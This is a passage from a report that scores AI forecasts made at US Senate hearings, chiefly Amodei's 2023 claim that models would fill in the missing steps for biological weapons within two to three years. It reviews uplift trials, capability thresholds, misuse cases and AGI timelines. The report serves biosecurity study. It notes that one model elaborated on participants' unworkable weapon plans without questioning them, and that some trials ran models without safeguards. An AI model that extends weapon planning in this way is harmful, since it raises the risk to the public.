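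Other summaries placed the warning further in the future than Amodei had. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023) listed biological weapons under "longer-term risks to humanity", although Amodei had called them a medium-term risk and told senators that such risks combined "imminence and severity". *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised the discussion of existential risks, a term that Amodei's written statement used only for long-term dangers.

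These differences would affect how the forecast is scored. Someone who scored it from Blumenthal's opening remarks would set the deadline a year too early, and someone who relied on the law firm's summary might conclude that it had no near deadline. Someone who used Blumenthal's later question would look for a machine that designs viruses by itself, which Amodei did not predict for 2026.

### The deadline

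Two years from the hearing is 25 July 2025 and three years is 25 July 2026, and the later date is the fair deadline. Amodei also mentioned 2026 in his closing answer, which could extend the deadline to the end of that year, but he said "two or three years" in the same answer, so the calendar years look like a rough restatement. A scorer who relies on a model released between late July and December 2026 should say so, because the score would then depend on the more generous reading.

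The date applies to the AI systems Amodei expected to exist, not to anything people would do with them. If a developer finished a model in June 2026 and testers examined it in October, the result would still count.

### Four possible criteria

Amodei did not say what observation would prove him right. His words suggest four possibilities:

- **Knowledge:** models can correctly and reliably supply the steps that in 2023 required a specialist.
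- **Help for novices in a laboratory:** beginners with a model do measurably better at practical work than beginners with only the internet.
- **Help for trained people with planning:** people with a background in biology produce measurably better plans when they use a model.
- **An attack:** someone carries out a biological attack with help from AI.

The knowledge criterion has the strongest support. "Fill in all the missing pieces" describes something a model does, and Amodei introduced the pieces as steps involving rare knowledge and expertise. Read strictly, "all" means the forecast fails if models still get even one step wrong. Anthropic also never told the public which steps it had in mind, so outside testers have to draw up their own list, which may not match Anthropic's.

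Researchers can test the next part of the claim, that a wider range of people would gain the "technical capability" for an attack, by measuring how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. Reading a correct answer does not give someone that capability if they can't carry out the work. The tests can be done safely by giving beginners harmless tasks that call for similar skills. If the model did not help them at all, that would be strong evidence against the spoken version, which referred to "enabling many more actors", and weaker evidence against the written version, where the claim was only that the range "could" widen. A small gain would not confirm either version, because doing somewhat better at one task is far from being able to mount a large-scale attack.

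Amodei's wording gives weaker support for scoring the forecast with a test of planning by trained people. A biologist who lacks one particular specialism belongs to the wider group that Amodei worried about, so a clear benefit to that biologist would be relevant. But helping someone who already had the ability does not increase the number of people who have it, and a better plan on paper may still fail in the laboratory. Such a result could support a verdict of "partly held" but could not establish the whole forecast.

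Amodei forecast what AI systems would be able to do. He plainly feared an attack, and called the risk "a grave threat to U.S. national security", but he did not predict one in any version of his testimony. The absence of an attack by July 2026 therefore does not refute his forecast. An attack by someone who had consulted a chatbot would not necessarily confirm it either, because the chatbot might have supplied only textbook information.

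The verdict should depend mainly on whether models could supply the missing steps by the deadline. Whether they helped novices in the laboratory should determine if the predicted consequence followed. If models could supply the steps by then but novices still could not use them, the verdict should be "partly held".

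## Biological weapons: what the tests found

The first two trials of whether AI helps people plan a biological attack came out within a year of Amodei's testimony, and neither showed a clear effect. At RAND, which Matheny headed, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan an attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI (2024) questioned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students about making a biological threat, and let half of each group use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by an average of 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

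Both studies used models from 2023, which Amodei said filled in the missing steps "incompletely and unreliably". A null result at that stage is therefore consistent with both his forecast and a sceptic's, and only the tests of 2025 and 2026 can distinguish between the two.

### What the models know

Models had overtaken specialists on written questions by early 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies every true statement in a list. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts, who could use the internet but not AI, averaged 22%. Since they got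 most answers wrong even with a search engine, the test probably includes some of the knowledge that Amodei said nobody could find on Google.

A short question can't show whether a model gets a long series of steps right. Anthropic tested this by having Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in the spring of 2026, write a complete plan for producing a difficult virus using a published method. Graders checked each plan at 18 points where a mistake would ruin the whole procedure. In five runs, the model worked alone, with software tools and without its safeguards. Its plans failed at three to five of these points, with an average of four.

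A plan with four such failures is right at 14 of the 18 points, or 78%, but anyone following it needs all 18 to be right. If the model had a 78% chance at each point, and the points were independent, it would write a flawless plan about once in 90 attempts (0.78¹⁸ ≈ 0.011). To succeed half the time, it would need to be right about 96% of the time at each point. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how a model can beat experts on single questions and still never write a flawless plan.

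Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts question the model about weapons of catastrophic scale. Their median score was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the grade for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The experts complained most often that it tended to suggest elaborate methods over simple ones that would work. It also stated guesses as confidently as established steps. Several found it most useful in the fields they knew least, though one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field, a problem a novice would have with every answer.

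The forecast about knowledge was partly correct. By July 2026, models could answer many questions that had once needed a specialist, often better than the specialist could. But Amodei spoke of filling in "all the missing pieces", and Mythos Preview left several gaps in every plan it wrote. A scorer who read "all" as "most" would count this part of the forecast as correct.

### Novices at a computer

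Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could get this knowledge out of the models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, and others had only the internet.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them, which is between three and four times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four collections with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts without them.

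Novices using models still missed many questions that the models could answer correctly on their own. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25% and experts 33%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Novices with models scored lower than those without (53% against 58%) on a long virology problem for which the organisers gave everyone the main published paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the models' advantage because participants no longer had to search for the method. The comparison had other faults, including a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models. If the explanation is correct, models may have helped on other problems partly by finding public information quickly, rather than by providing knowledge that novices could not otherwise get.

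The study is also relevant to Amodei's condition about guardrails. Of the participants with models, 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The test problems were less obviously dangerous than a request for a weapon, so this result does not show that the safeguards would have failed against an open attempt to build one.

### Novices in a laboratory

The first public laboratory trial was very small. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none of whom had laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five could use only the internet. Three people in the o1 group succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one in the internet-only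 group.

That gap could easily be due to chance. If four of the ten participants were going to succeed whatever tools they had, a random draw would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that, after a second attempt, four of five participants had succeeded with AI and three of five without it, but their own account of the two attempts adds up to only two of five without it. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither rate shows what a beginner could do alone. The team had also tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which often told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

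Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The second anniversary of Amodei's testimony fell midway through, so the trial tested the early end of his range. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had spent more than two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over the eight weeks.

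The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and blocked AI tools for the other 76. The models ran without safety classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Participants attempted five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The organisers stated each goal but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Before the trial began, the organisers registered completion of all three as the main measure.

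Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

The group with models did better on most of the other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded against 55% of the group without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the figures were 80% and 63% (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate reduction in the chance of success and well over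 a doubling. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

### Why nine completions settle little

Only nine people finished the core tasks. Two more completions in the group with models would have put it ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%.

The organisers had expected many more people to finish. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. In a group of 77, doubled odds would mean nine or ten completions, compared with five using the internet alone.

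The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If mid-2025 models had turned beginners into competent virologists, far more than four of the 77 would have finished. A legislator who took Amodei's "2 to 3 years" to mean that this would happen after two years could conclude that it had not happened.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. In METR's account, one of the trial's organisers concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

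One explanation for why the models helped so little is that the tasks required tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something or watching someone else do it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If manual skill was the main obstacle, a model that writes better text would not remove it.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported an analysis of the trial's conversations and notebooks by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They found that only 29 people with models had used a plan that could have worked on the DNA task, and 12 of them, or 41%, succeeded. The original team had counted 56 people with models as requesting the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made the manual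 work look like the main obstacle.

The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more skilled. Still, it suggests that much of the failure came from the models' advice rather than the participants' practical skills, and advice can improve quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They measured the quality of the advice, however, not how well novices did with it. In November 2026 they still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

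The forecast about novices in a laboratory is scored "still open", even though its date for the models has passed. The Active Site trial used models about a year older than the forecast allowed, and a later trial of a model from June 2026 could still settle the forecast. According to METR, the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

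### What forecasters expected of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

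| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The superforecasters' advantage seems to have come mostly from knowing how hard the work would be for a beginner. Their two medians differed by eight percentage points and the virologists' by ten, so the two groups expected a similar benefit from the models. The virologists knew the work best but greatly overestimated how many beginners could do it, which adds to the doubts about relying on experts' impressions, as Amodei did in 2023.

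After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters re-estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected later models to help only a little more. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice.

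### Planning by trained people

William Saunders told senators in September 2024 that OpenAI's o1, released days earlier, was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI had published the same finding. Saunders was describing what a model could already do, so his statement isn't a forecast. It came 14 months after Amodei's testimony and marks an early stage of the ability Amodei predicted, though Amodei worried mainly about non-experts.

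Anthropic then began running planning trials on its own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared, including OpenAI, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before.

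The trials of Mythos Preview used biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons. In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write the same kind of virus plan that the model had attempted alone. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of 18 and did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Nobody wrote a complete plan, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Mythos Preview had averaged 4.0 alone, so the biologists do not seem to have caught many of its mistakes.

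In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to design a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed, and they judged the results similar to those with earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

These groups were small, and the company tested its own product. Conditions also varied, as people using the older Opus 4.5 had four days to use their 16 hours, while people using Opus 4.6 had three. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The comparison with the internet-only group still meets the criterion, which required only that trained people write measurably better plans. The forecast was correct about planning by trained people, but this result can't establish the forecast as a whole.

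### "Cannot rule out" and "shown"

Company announcements about dangerous models can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. An Anthropic policy ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. Amodei told senators to expect something close to this.

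In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model gave this level of help. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

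Under such a rule, the developer adds safeguards unless its tests show that a model is below the threshold, so uncertainty alone triggers them. METR points out that once models outscored experts on the older benchmarks, developers could no longer use those benchmarks to rule out the risk. But a high score did not prove that a beginner could make anything with a model's help. A few weeks after Opus 4's release, Active Site gave it and other models to novices, and the trial detected no benefit on the core tasks.

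A developer may well be sensible to act when tests "cannot rule out" a danger, since waiting for proof could allow serious harm. A scorer needs stronger evidence to count a forecast as correct, because otherwise a forecaster could get credit for predicting any danger that is hard to measure.

Anthropic's wording became firmer in 2026. In June, it said it would "treat" Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons, and that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and so had the lower level of ability. It concluded that neither model had crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes.

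These judgements go further than "cannot rule out", but they are still a company's reading of its own tests. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of the higher threshold. It also warned that the human evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its conclusions on biological and chemical risks. Amodei still runs Anthropic, so a finding that its models are dangerous supports his forecast, but it also costs the company money because the company has to restrict what customers can do.

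### Attacks and suspected misuse

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could also support the development of biological weapons. The research involved viruses and toxins, and some of it had links to state or military institutions. In one case, the researcher had access only to weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. In another, a stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

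Anthropic said that it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. But Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who saw the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Most of the research had a plausible medical or defensive purpose, so outsiders can't easily tell which interpretation is right.

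Even on Weber's reading, the cases are closer to Matheny's warning than to Amodei's. The people involved were working scientists, so AI may have made their work faster or more ambitious, but it did not enable people who lacked the expertise to make biological weapons.

None of the five cases was an attack. The attack criterion cannot be scored, because Amodei never forecast that an attack would happen by 2026. It would also be hard to apply, because the developer or the police would usually hold the conversations that could show whether an attacker had relied on AI, and for what.

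### The verdict on the forecast

Amodei's forecast was partly right. Models gained much of the specialist knowledge he described within his two to three years, though trials published at the time gave little sign of it. With their safeguards off, the models helped trained biologists write better plans, but the plans still contained errors that would have ruined them. The one large laboratory trial did not show that beginners could turn the models' answers into results.

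Two other readings would change the verdict. Someone who took "all the missing pieces" literally would mark the forecast as failed, because every plan from Mythos Preview had gaps. Someone who accepted Anthropic's threshold as the resolution criterion would say the forecast came true in June 2026, about a month before its deadline. But that second reading relies on a judgement by the forecaster's own company, and the threshold of significant help is lower than the standard he set in his testimony. The spoken forecast has less support than the more cautious written one, and neither gets a Brier score.

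The best way to improve on this verdict would be a laboratory trial in which novices used a model from the first half of 2026. If they clearly outperformed people with only the internet on the whole sequence of tasks, the case for "held" would be much stronger. If they did not, even with a model that no longer made the mistakes seen in 2025, manual skill would look like a more lasting barrier than Amodei suggested in his testimony.

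## Timelines to human-level AI and the claimed pace of progress

Amodei based his warning about biological weapons on the speed at which AI was improving. Other witnesses predicted from the same trend that developers might soon build AI as capable as people. Most of them gave a range of years, and by December 2026 none of those ranges had ended.

### The dates and what they referred to

Bengio told senators in July 2023 that researchers had once expected human-level intelligence to be decades or centuries away, and that it could now arrive "within a few years or decades". *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) is more exact. It defines human-level AI as systems comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks, and gives a range of "a few years to a couple of decades". Bengio was most worried about arrival within five years, because scientists, regulators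 and international organisations would probably need longer than that to reduce the dangers.

Toner mostly reported what other people thought. In the September 2024 transcript by Hendrix, Toner says that many people inside the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some believed it "could be as close as one to three years away". Toner's own position was "I don't know how long we have". At the same hearing, Saunders called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years", though he saw "significant gaps" still to close (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Altman said that AGI may take a long time, but gave no deadline that could be scored.

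Forecasts in 2025 had nearer dates and firmer wording. Toner testified again that spring, this time to a House subcommittee. According to *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, her research centre at Georgetown, the heads of the leading companies claimed that they would likely reach AGI within two to five years. In June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He avoided the term AGI. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) wrote instead of "powerful AI", a major advance on existing systems that one could picture as "a country of geniuses" in a data centre. IT Brew (2025) reported that he thought it could be built by late 2026 or early 2027.

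| Whose forecast | Date of testimony | What would arrive | Time given | Latest date that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | July 2023 | AI equal to or better than humans on most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades | About July 2043 |
| Some company insiders, reported by Toner | September 2024 | AI roughly as smart or capable as a human | 1–3 years | September 2027 |
| Many company insiders, reported by Toner | September 2024 | The same | 10 or 20 years | September 2044 |
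| Saunders | September 2024 | Autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | "As little as three years" | None |
| Company heads, reported by Toner | Spring 2025 | AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields | 2–5 years | Spring 2030 |
| Clark | June 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | About March 2027 |

Saunders's forecast has no latest date because "as little as" marks the early end of a range. If nobody has built AGI by September 2027, he can fairly say that he only called three years plausible.

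The definitions in the third column matter as much as the dates, because some are harder to meet than others. A system could satisfy Bengio's definition by doing well at most mental tasks set one at a time. Saunders's definition also requires a system to work alone for long periods and to do most jobs. Russell, who gave no date, used the most demanding definition, machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension", so a single lasting weakness would rule a system out.

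Despite long experience evaluating AI, Mitchell could not say what "human level intelligence" would mean in a machine, and proposed comparing systems with people on particular tasks instead. A scorer has to do something similar anyway, since nobody can observe human-level intelligence directly.

### Why a range of decades can hardly fail

A forecast earns credit by ruling out outcomes, and Bengio's written range ruled out very little that anyone could check soon. Human-level AI would have fit the range if it had arrived in 2026, and it will also fit if it arrives in 2035 or 2042. The spoken version is even vaguer, because "decades" might mean two decades or nine.

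The written range rules out some dates that Bengio's earlier estimate allowed. He wrote that he had previously expected human-level AI in somewhere between a few decades and a century. An arrival in 2060 would fit that estimate but contradict the new one. It may take until 2043 to find out whether the new range is right.

Bengio's account of what AI systems still lacked could be checked sooner. He wrote that he and LeCun thought current systems were missing some abilities related to reasoning, while Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with them, thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known. Bengio added that researchers "could be close to a breakthrough" on the missing parts. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Saunders testified that it had gone from failing to qualify for a prestigious computing competition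 for school students to winning a gold medal. This supports Bengio's hunch, but he gave no deadline, and o1 may not have supplied everything he thought was missing.

The senators would have learned much more from probabilities for particular dates than from the range. Suppose two witnesses both say "a few years to a couple of decades", but one privately gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by July 2028 and the other gives it 60%. Their testimony would sound the same, but a senator who believed the second witness's number would have far more reason to hurry. If the witnesses had stated their numbers, their Brier scores would be 0.90 and 0.16 if human-level AI arrived by then, and 0.0025 and 0.36 if it did not.

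Bengio did offer one number at the hearing, saying that by his calculations the right regulation and liability rules could cut the probability of a rogue AI appearing "by maybe a factor of 100". Nobody can score this claim because he gave no starting probability or date. A cut from 50% to 0.5% would be far more valuable than one from 0.1% to 0.001%.

Bengio's later statements are hard to compare with his first because they concern different events. In comments to the National AI Advisory Committee, he put loss of control over AI at "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". The Independent later reported his view that major risks could be inevitable within five to ten years unless companies acted, and that people should feel the urgency "in case it's just three years". Neither statement gives a date for human-level AI, so the figures don't show whether his timeline for it grew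 shorter or barely moved.

### Saunders's "at least a 10% chance"

At the end of the September 2024 hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders answered a slightly different question, saying that when he had thought about it, he had seen "at least a 10% chance" of something capable of catastrophe arriving in roughly three years. He said many people at OpenAI would talk about similar things, then added that "it's probably going to be longer".

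This is one of the few timelines in the hearings with a number attached, but "at least" makes that number a minimum, so his actual estimate, p, could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. If the event happens, his Brier score, where lower is better, is (p − 1)², which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.81. If it does not happen, his score is p², which could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

The remark that it would probably take longer narrows this down. If it refers to the same event, p was below 50%.

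| What Saunders's words imply | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 10%" alone | 0 to 0.81 | 0.01 to 1 |
| "At least 10%" and "probably" longer | 0.25 to 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.25 |

On the second reading, his Brier score will be worse than that of a constant 50% forecast if the danger arrives on time, and better if it does not. That would be a strange way to judge a man who left his job over the danger, because a 10% risk of catastrophe can justify a great deal of preparation. The Brier score measures only the accuracy of the probability, not the usefulness of the warning.

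The event also needs a definition. Earlier in the hearing, Saunders described models with significant catastrophic risks as ones that could start to help novices create biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. The deadline is 17 September 2027, and the part of his forecast about biological weapons is best left "still open". OpenAI has treated one of its products as "High" risk in biology, which a generous scorer could count as such a model, but the company did so only as a precaution.

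### How senators shortened the timelines

In July 2023 Blumenthal told the three witnesses, speaking of superhuman AI, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," and added that it was perhaps a couple of years off. None of them had said this. Bengio's range included decades, Russell had offered no date, and Amodei had put truly autonomous systems in his long-term category. Bengio's range was also for a different event, AI that matches people, and he expected superhuman systems to follow once developers had built that.

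Bengio corrected the date almost immediately. In the printed record of the Senate Judiciary Committee, he says there is "a lot of uncertainty" and repeats that human-level AI could take a few years or a couple of decades, because "research is impossible to predict". He also said that the trend was very concerning, which a listener could take as some support for the shorter date.

Blumenthal did something similar in September 2024, before any witness had spoken. He said the idea that AGI might come in 10 or 20 years was no longer far-fetched, then added that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". He presumably took both ranges from Toner's written statement. Toner described them as concurrent views, the longer held by many insiders and the shorter by some, but Blumenthal presented the shorter range as having replaced the longer.

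If scored as a forecast, the senator's July 2023 remark failed, because July 2025 passed without superhuman AI. The remark was meant to summarise Bengio's forecast, which remains open. A critic who relied on the senator's words could wrongly count the failed forecast against the witnesses.

Blumenthal may not have cared much about the exact year, since he closed the 2024 hearing by saying that the date "isn't that important" and that he would not believe anyone who told him there were five or ten years to spare. Harris had just made a better argument that the date was not important. He said that people who feared human extinction and people who worried about bias and deepfakes turned out to want the same rules on liability, licensing and the labelling of AI content. If so, Congress could pass those rules without settling when AGI will come.

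Other testimony depended heavily on when advanced AI would arrive. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough on safety, Toner replied that it "depends entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". Bengio was concerned about a five-year timeline because governments work slowly. Amodei used a timeline to argue for building chip factories in America faster. In the July 2023 transcript by Hendrix, he says that moving production would take perhaps five to seven years, while some "very scary applications" were two to three years away and truly autonomous AI "maybe not much longer than that".

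By the end of that hearing Amodei had become vaguer, placing the risks of AI copying itself without human control in "some unspecified period after that", so his remarks on autonomous AI cannot be scored. A policy that takes seven years to carry out needs a better estimate.

### Amodei's growth rates

Amodei was much more specific about the three growth rates behind his forecasts, which were for chips per model, chip speed and algorithms. He wrote that progress was "predictable" and that the factors behind it were "not likely to slow down anytime soon". The rates described the present, but he extrapolated from them over two to three years, so they imply a forecast through July 2026.

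*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the total computing used to train the largest models grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to May 2024. That total depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Another Epoch study, *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023), found that chip speed had doubled every 2.3 years, or grown by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Dividing the growth in computing by the growth in chip speed shows that the number of chips multiplied by training time grew by a factor of 3.0 to 3.7 a year. Training runs were also getting longer, so the number of chips grew somewhat more slowly, but probably still within Amodei's range of two to five times a year.

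Chip speed itself grew a little more slowly than he said, doubling every 2.3 years rather than every one to two. But the 2.3-year figure compares chips doing arithmetic at the same precision, and developers had gained a further large speed-up by switching to less precise arithmetic. His figure is defensible if that gain is counted.

Amodei's largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same level of performance. He said it was roughly doubling each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that it was growing about sixfold a year. Over three years, doubling yields an eightfold gain, while sixfold growth yields a 216-fold gain.

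| Yearly growth | Amodei, July 2023 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per model | 2 to 5 times | 3.0 to 3.7 times, including longer training |
| Chip speed | 1.4 to 2 times | 1.35 times, at fixed precision |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 2 times | About 6 times |
| All combined | 5.7 to 20 times | 24 to 30 times |

The bottom row is only a rough guide because it multiplies estimates that cover different years. It suggests that Amodei, who had an interest in making AI sound powerful, understated the pace by his own measure. His rate for algorithms was too low. His two hardware rates were reasonable descriptions of 2023, but the Epoch studies provide little evidence about the three years after the hearing, and developers no longer routinely publish how much computing they use. These figures therefore cannot be used to score whether the number of chips per model kept growing at his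 rate until 2026.

Some evidence contradicts his claim that nothing would slow down soon. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023. The estimate covers the whole industry's purchases, not the chips behind any one model, and 2.5 times a year is still very fast. But if the supply of computing power grows more slowly, companies can keep up the old rate of growth for their largest models only by giving each one a bigger share.

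### How close AI was in December 2026

None of these rates shows how close AI is to doing a person's job. Epoch AI tested that more directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) by giving six recent models tasks from its own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%.

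On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

The gap between the two leading models is also a reason to be careful about using test scores to track progress towards AGI. Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but they were 17 percentage points apart on the group's own work. A rising index may be good evidence that models are improving without showing how much of a job they can do.

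AGI had not arrived by Saunders's definition, which covers most economically valuable work, or by Russell's stricter one. Epoch found that the best public models fell short at one small organisation's desk work, which ought to suit them better than nursing or plumbing. This evidence is limited because Epoch's standard for its own researchers may be higher than what most employers accept. Still, someone who thinks Saunders's definition has been met would need to explain why the models did not reach that standard on any task.

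Bengio's definition is harder to apply, because the result depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a question with a checkable answer, there is a good case that AI had matched or passed people on most tasks. Models had outscored specialists on written questions in virology by early 2025, and by late 2026 AI had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. If a task is a piece of work that takes days and requires judgement about what matters, Epoch's results suggest that AI had not reached that level. Toner's phrase, "roughly as smart or capable as a human", is even more open to interpretation. Work of the second kind seems a fairer test of the company heads' forecast of AI as capable as human experts in many fields, since people pay experts for finished work.

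Clark's forecast will be the first to reach its deadline. AI that proves major theorems could arguably be called a genius, but a country of geniuses would presumably also manage the ordinary research that Epoch set. The word "buildable" makes the forecast harder to score, because a company could say in March 2027 that it knew how to build such a system but had chosen not to, or that it had built one and was keeping it private. If Anthropic made such a claim, it would be judging its own co-founder's forecast, unless it had named beforehand the tests that "powerful AI" would have to pass and let someone else run them.

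## Predicted abilities: agents and scientific work

Some witnesses predicted specific abilities, and these predictions are easier to check than predictions of AGI. Marcus and Amodei both talked about agents in 2023, using the early program AutoGPT as their example. Amodei also wrote that AI might help people reach "extraordinary insights" in science and engineering within two to three years, a period that ended on 25 July 2026.

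### AutoGPT

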